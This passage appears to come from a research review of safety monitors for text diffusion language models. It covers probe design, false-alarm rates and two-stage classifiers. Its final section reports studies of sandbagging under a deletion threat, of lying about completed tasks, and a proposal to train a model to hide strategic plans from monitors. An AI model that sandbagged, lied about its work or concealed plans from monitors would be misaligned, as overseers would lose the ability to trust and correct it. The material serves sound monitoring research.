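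Liu, Chen and colleagues' comparison gives this reading some support. They trained Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier given only the prompt, on the same data as D²-Monitor. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix, compared with 89.5 for D²-Monitor on the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B. When they trained both on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, the prompt classifier scored 80.4 and D²-Monitor scored 73 to 75. D²-Monitor is far smaller and takes less compute to run, but it hasn't been shown to detect anything that can't be detected from the prompt alone.

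Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that a monitor that recognises requests often misses the ones the model would answer, which are the ones it would be useful to catch. He rewrote 647 harmful requests to be more or less explicit and gave them to Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. On the indirect versions, a linear probe trained on WildGuardMix caught 67% of the requests the model refused but only 21% of those it answered.

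Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, developed a way to tell the two kinds of signal apart. Take the prompts on which models A and B disagree, so that exactly one of them refuses. Let π_AB be the chance that a monitor reading A's activity gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Then calculate

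Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both monitors measure only how harmful the prompt is, and therefore rank the prompts identically. If A's monitor is right 70% of the time, B's is right 30% of the time, because B answered every prompt that A refused. The two rates sum to 1, so Π is zero. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decision.

Across ordinary language models, Π was 0.04 when measured from the activity at the end of the request and 0.23 when measured just before the reply. Information about the request and the decision can thus come from different places in the same network. Nobody has reported this calculation for text diffusion models, but LLaDA and Dream would suit it because they don't refuse exactly the same prompts.

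### One prompt, many seeds

A more direct test would keep the prompt fixed and let the outcome vary:

1. Choose harmful prompts that a text diffusion model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.
2. Run each prompt a hundred times with random token choices, and label every finished answer as harmful or not.
3. Train a probe for each denoising step on some of the prompts, using these labels.
4. On the remaining prompts, measure how often a harmful run scores higher than a harmless run of the same prompt.

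A probe that detects only the request would score 50%, because the request is the same in both runs. In a masked model, the score at the first step must also be 50%, since every run starts from the same blank canvas. The probe would first be able to detect the decision itself at the step where the score rises above 50%. DiffusionGemma's canvas starts with random tokens, so its score could in principle be above 50% at the first step.

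Enough prompts with mixed outcomes probably exist. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four ordinary language models, five times each at a temperature of 1. Between 13% and 24% of the prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the five runs. But requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so prompts with mixed outcomes may not represent the most dangerous ones.

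Research on correct and incorrect answers suggests how much this control could matter. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure of a model's confidence on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The measure favoured the right answer 80.1% of the time when the answers were to different questions, but only 58.3% when they were to the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the usual score, which pools all pairs, was

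0.0095 × 58.3 + 0.9905 × 80.1 ≈ 79.9%

The pooled score almost completely hid the weak result within questions. A detector tested on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts could have the same problem.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) has already used this design with text diffusion models, comparing passing and failing attempts at the same problem. Applying it to harmful answers would mainly require new labels.

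The test would also need a comparison with the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied to the openings of two answers to the same question picked the correct answer 74% of the time, but a simple classifier that counted words in those openings did about as well. For a text diffusion model, the equivalent would be a classifier that reads the half-finished canvas. If it matched the probe, monitoring the internal activity would give no earlier warning than reading the text.

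### False alarms and computation

Even a detector that reads the decision correctly will raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and an early detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of harmless requests. A second check then examines only the flagged requests, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. For a million requests:

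| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| After the second check | 855 | 999 | 46% |

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second removes 95% of the false alarms and loses only 45 harmful requests. But in Karne's tests, 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would by chance, so a real second check might help less.

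Real detectors have similar trouble with rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.879. If 1 in 1,000 cases were an attack, only 0.4% of its alerts would be for actual attacks. D²-Monitor, on the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B, caught 85% of unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix and wrongly flagged 6.4% of safe ones. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were unsafe, about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would actually be unsafe, although ordinary traffic might trigger fewer false alarms than WildGuardMix's deliberately difficult prompts.

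Two-stage systems can still work in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes one that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A probe on the model's activity passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of requests and adds 3.5% to the computation required. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a check by the larger classifier.

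In the invented example, the early detector flags 2.1% of all requests. If the service stops every flagged run at step 5 of 50, it avoids 90% of the steps in those runs:

0.0209 × 0.9 ≈ 1.9% of all computation

About 96% of that saving comes from stopping harmless users' runs. If the second check also works at step 5 and the service stops only the confirmed runs, the saving falls to 0.17%. If the second check needs the finished text, the flagged runs have to continue and the service saves nothing. At this rate of harmful requests, lower computing costs are therefore a poor reason to choose an early detector over a check of the final text.

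### Deception and sabotage

There is very little evidence about deception and sabotage in text diffusion models. Engels and colleagues ran two relevant tests on DiffusionGemma, but neither produced a usable comparison with Gemma 4. In the first, they threatened the model with deletion if it showed advanced knowledge of weapons, to see whether it would deliberately answer wrongly. At least one of the two models reacted too little for a comparison. In the second, they asked about a chart they had removed, to see whether the model would lie about having done the task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The finding that the two models are similarly monitorable therefore comes from tests that gave them no particular reason to hide anything.

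Probes for deception in ordinary language models have had a problem like the one with prompt labels. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), earlier probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in tests of strategic deception. But if the model follows its instructions in every training example, the true answer and the answer the instructions call for are always the same, and a probe can learn either one. Across four models, the mean AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376, worse than guessing. Including examples where the two answers differed solved the problem in a controlled task.

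Checking the final text may not be enough either. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hidden intentions in other models' answers, such as unsafe code or slanted political framing. The judges' precision fell sharply when only 5% of the answers contained such an intention.

Engels and colleagues propose training a version of DiffusionGemma to plan strategically between denoising steps and keep the plan out of its answer. Researchers would then know which runs contained a hidden plan, and could measure whether a monitor of the intermediate states detects plans that a monitor of the final text misses.
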